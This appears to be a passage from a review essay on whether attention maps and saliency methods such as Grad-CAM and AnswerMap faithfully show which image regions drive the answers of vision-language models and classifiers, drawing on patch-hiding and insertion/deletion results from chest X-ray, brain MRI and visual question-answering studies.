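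LLaVA-RAD's positive correlation means little, even though it looks like the best result in the table. The model gave the same answer 99.1% of the time when it received only the text, so it was barely using the X-ray. A rank correlation ignores the size of effects, so if hiding three patches changes the margin by 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.0003, the ranks are the same as for changes of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Attention may match the order of these tiny effects, but it can't explain an answer that the model would have given without the X-ray.

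On VinDr-CXR, as on PadChest, attention was a very weak guide to which patches matter, but its correlation with influence was positive rather than negative. For the three MedGemma versions, the correlation was between +0.053 and +0.061, and between 7.5% and 10.5% of the attention was in the radiologist's box. The negative correlation on PadChest is therefore not a general property of these models.

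The audit gives no such correlation for the classifiers, so their results don't confirm that a good map would pass the patch-hiding test. It reports an insertion test for one classifier, which scored 0.690 with its own map and 0.666 with random order. This difference of 0.024 is statistically significant but small, and some of the vision-language models may have differed from random by as much, since their effects also ranged up to 0.024 in size.

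Sadanandan and Behzadan also tested CheXagent, a specialist X-ray model whose attention they could not extract. They compared hiding the radiologist's box with hiding a random region of the same size. On PadChest, hiding the box lowered the margin by only 0.038 more than hiding the random region, a difference within the margin of error. On VinDr-CXR, the difference was 0.568 with a grey fill and 0.692 with a blur, so the grey patch's resemblance to disease can't explain the effect. A vision-language model can therefore depend on the region a radiologist would mark, at least on some datasets, and researchers can show this without a heatmap.

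### Training that improves the maps

Chefer and colleagues' six maps ranked in almost the same order on localization and perturbation scores, but all six came from one transformer. When training changes the model, the two kinds of score can diverge.

Akter and colleagues trained a convolutional network to distinguish three types of brain tumour in 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients. In a second version, they added a loss that makes the Grad-CAM map follow the image, so that flipping the scan also flips the map. The second version's maps fitted the tumours better than the first's, although this training used no tumour masks.

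| Score | Ordinary training | With the added loss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.63% | 94.87% |
| Pointing game | 27.24% | 36.02% |
| Mass inside the tumour | 11.17% | 18.01% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |

The insertion score improved, the deletion score got worse, and a third test, which removes larger regions, gave 0.57 for both networks. The changes in insertion and deletion were smaller than the standard deviation across the five groups of patients used for testing, which was 0.06 to 0.07.

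The insertion and deletion scores changed by the same amount in the same direction, so the gap between them is 0.37 for both networks. The higher-scoring network may simply stay more confident when part of a scan is missing, which would raise both scores even if its map is no more faithful. Removing and restoring pixels in random order would show how much of each change comes from this general tolerance of missing pixels.

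Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, found improvements in both kinds of score after training directly on masks. Let α be the average Grad-CAM value inside the object's mask and β the average outside it. They minimised

loss = classification loss + λ(β − α)

where λ sets the weight of the second term, which rewards bright values on the object and dark ones elsewhere. They trained six networks, including a ViT-Base, on breast ultrasound scans, pets and flowers, and compared them with networks trained on rougher target regions derived from CLIP.

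The maps' IoU with the masks rose to between 33.8% and 80.7%, compared with 1.8% to 12.5% for the CLIP-guided networks. The area under the deletion curve was 39% smaller and the area under the insertion curve 35.3% larger. A general change in confidence would move both areas the same way, so it can't account for this result. The CLIP-guided maps were a weak baseline, but Hundal and colleagues report similar trends in comparisons with networks trained only to classify.

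It is less clear what the training changed. The new maps cover most of the object, and hiding most of an object will worsen the predictions of any classifier that depends on it. The older networks may have depended on the object just as much, even though their maps did not show it. On the pet photographs, for example, the two versions of ViT-Base had accuracies of 85.5% and 85.9%, although their maps had IoUs of 80.2% and 3.2%.

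Hiding the pixels inside the object's mask in both networks, instead of the area each map marks, would tell the two possibilities apart. If both networks lose the same amount of confidence, the training improved only the map. If the mask-trained network loses more, it has also come to rely more on the object. The same comparison would help answer this question for Baniecki and colleagues' X-ray networks, where it also remains open.

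### Hiding what a model attends to in photographs

Zhu, Cheng and Zhao (2026), in *Decompose, Look, and Reason*, used V* Bench to test a system that breaks a question into steps and looks for visual evidence at each one. The system answered 83.8% of the 191 questions correctly. Hiding random regions lowered this to 77.7%, while hiding the same number of attended regions lowered it to 36.5%. That is a loss of about 90 correct answers, compared with about 12 for random regions.

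This result doesn't carry over to the ordinary attention maps of vision-language models. The map comes from a separate component that the researchers added to Qwen3-VL-8B. Training rewarded this component for matching another model's attention map whenever the answer was right, which directly encouraged it to focus on relevant places. The questions also favour a large difference between hiding the attended region and hiding a random one. If a question is about the colour of one tiny object, finding the object is nearly the same as finding the region that affects the answer, because hiding the object removes the only evidence and a random region will usually miss it.

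In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) asked whether a sharp map of ordinary attention is a sign of a correct answer in LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. For 3,090 questions, they measured how widely the attention was spread and how many clusters it formed. The correlations with correctness were −0.012 for spread and 0.001 for number of clusters, both indistinguishable from zero.

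Yet hiding the 30% of patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points for LLaVA and 11.3 for PaliGemma. Mann and colleagues conclude that attention is necessary for extracting visual information but doesn't indicate whether the model will interpret it correctly. They don't report the effect of hiding a random 30%, which would probably also lower accuracy, so it is unknown how much of the drop is specific to the attended patches. A companion paper, *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026), reports the same drops and correlations, but largely the same team wrote it, so it is not an independent replication.

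The two findings are compatible because the attended region can affect a model's answers even if the sharpness of its attention doesn't predict which answers are right. Suppose a model attends sharply to the right object in all of 100 pictures and answers 70 questions correctly. Hiding the object reduces the number of correct answers to 60, so the object affects the answers. But the attention is equally sharp for the 70 right answers and the 30 wrong ones, so its sharpness can't be used to tell them apart.

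Focused attention and correct answers do not always occur together. In about 15% of the LLaVA failures that Mann and colleagues examined, attention formed a single tight cluster on the relevant object. For example, the model could attend to a chair and still answer that there was no chair. In about 22% of correct answers, attention was scattered, mostly because the question was about the whole scene, such as whether the day was rainy. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) also found that vision-language models often attend to the right evidence but fail to use it.

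Mann and colleagues' two measures capture how sharp the attention is but not whether it is on the object in question, so a tight cluster on the wrong object counts as sharp. Attention on the right object could therefore still predict correct answers, despite the near-zero correlations they found. A network trained on LLaVA's full maps from all 32 layers could tell right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.725, while a similar test on the model's internal vectors reached 0.956.

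### Asking about one strip at a time

*AnswerMap* (2026) builds a map from a model's answers instead of its attention. It cuts the image into eight horizontal and eight vertical strips, shows each strip to the model alone, and asks whether it contains what the question is about. If pᵢ is the probability of "yes" for row i and qⱼ the probability for column j, then the value of the cell where they cross is

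Mᵢⱼ = pᵢ qⱼ

Testing an 8 by 8 map with strips takes 16 runs of the model. Hiding each cell in turn takes 65, including one run with the full image. Unlike hiding cells, the strips test whether part of the image is sufficient by itself.

To test the maps, the researchers hid the eight brightest of the 64 cells and counted how many of the model's correct answers changed. The table gives the percentages for Qwen3-VL-4B on TextVQA, where the answers are words visible in a photograph, and on GQA, where the answers are about objects and their relations.

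| Cells hidden | TextVQA | GQA |
|---|---|---|
| Brightest in AnswerMap | 53.4 | 22.4 |
| Most influential when hidden one at a time | 48.8 | 18.2 |
| Brightest in gradient-weighted attention | 36.8 | 17.1 |
| Brightest in the best attention layer | 18.8 | 3.0 |
| Brightest in attention rollout | 9.5 | 3.4 |
| Random | 8.2 | 4.5 |

The regions highlighted by the best attention layer mattered more to the answer than random ones on TextVQA, but not on GQA. Replacing the grey fill with a blur barely changed the TextVQA figures (54.0 for AnswerMap and 19.3 for the best attention layer), so the fill colour doesn't explain the gap between the two. The comparison is somewhat unfavourable to attention because the researchers chose the layer by how well it agreed with the places the model pointed to, not by its effect on answers, and they did not test individual localization heads.

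AnswerMap's lead over hiding cells one at a time is less secure. On three other models, it was between 0.4 and 0.8 percentage points, so the main advantage of the strips is that they need about a quarter as many runs. Multiplying rows by columns can also highlight empty cells. If one cup is in the top left corner and another is in the bottom right, both rows and both columns get a "yes", and the map highlights the two empty corners as well.

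The same method shows that hiding a region can change an answer even when the region doesn't contain the object the answer names. On POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a named object is in a picture, the model wrongly said "yes" 223 times. Hiding the region that AnswerMap marked changed 69.5% of these false answers, compared with 11.2% for a random region. For correct "yes" answers, the figures were 41.0% and 1.4%. The false answers were less stable in general, but they also depended on particular parts of the picture, even though it contained no object for an annotator to outline.
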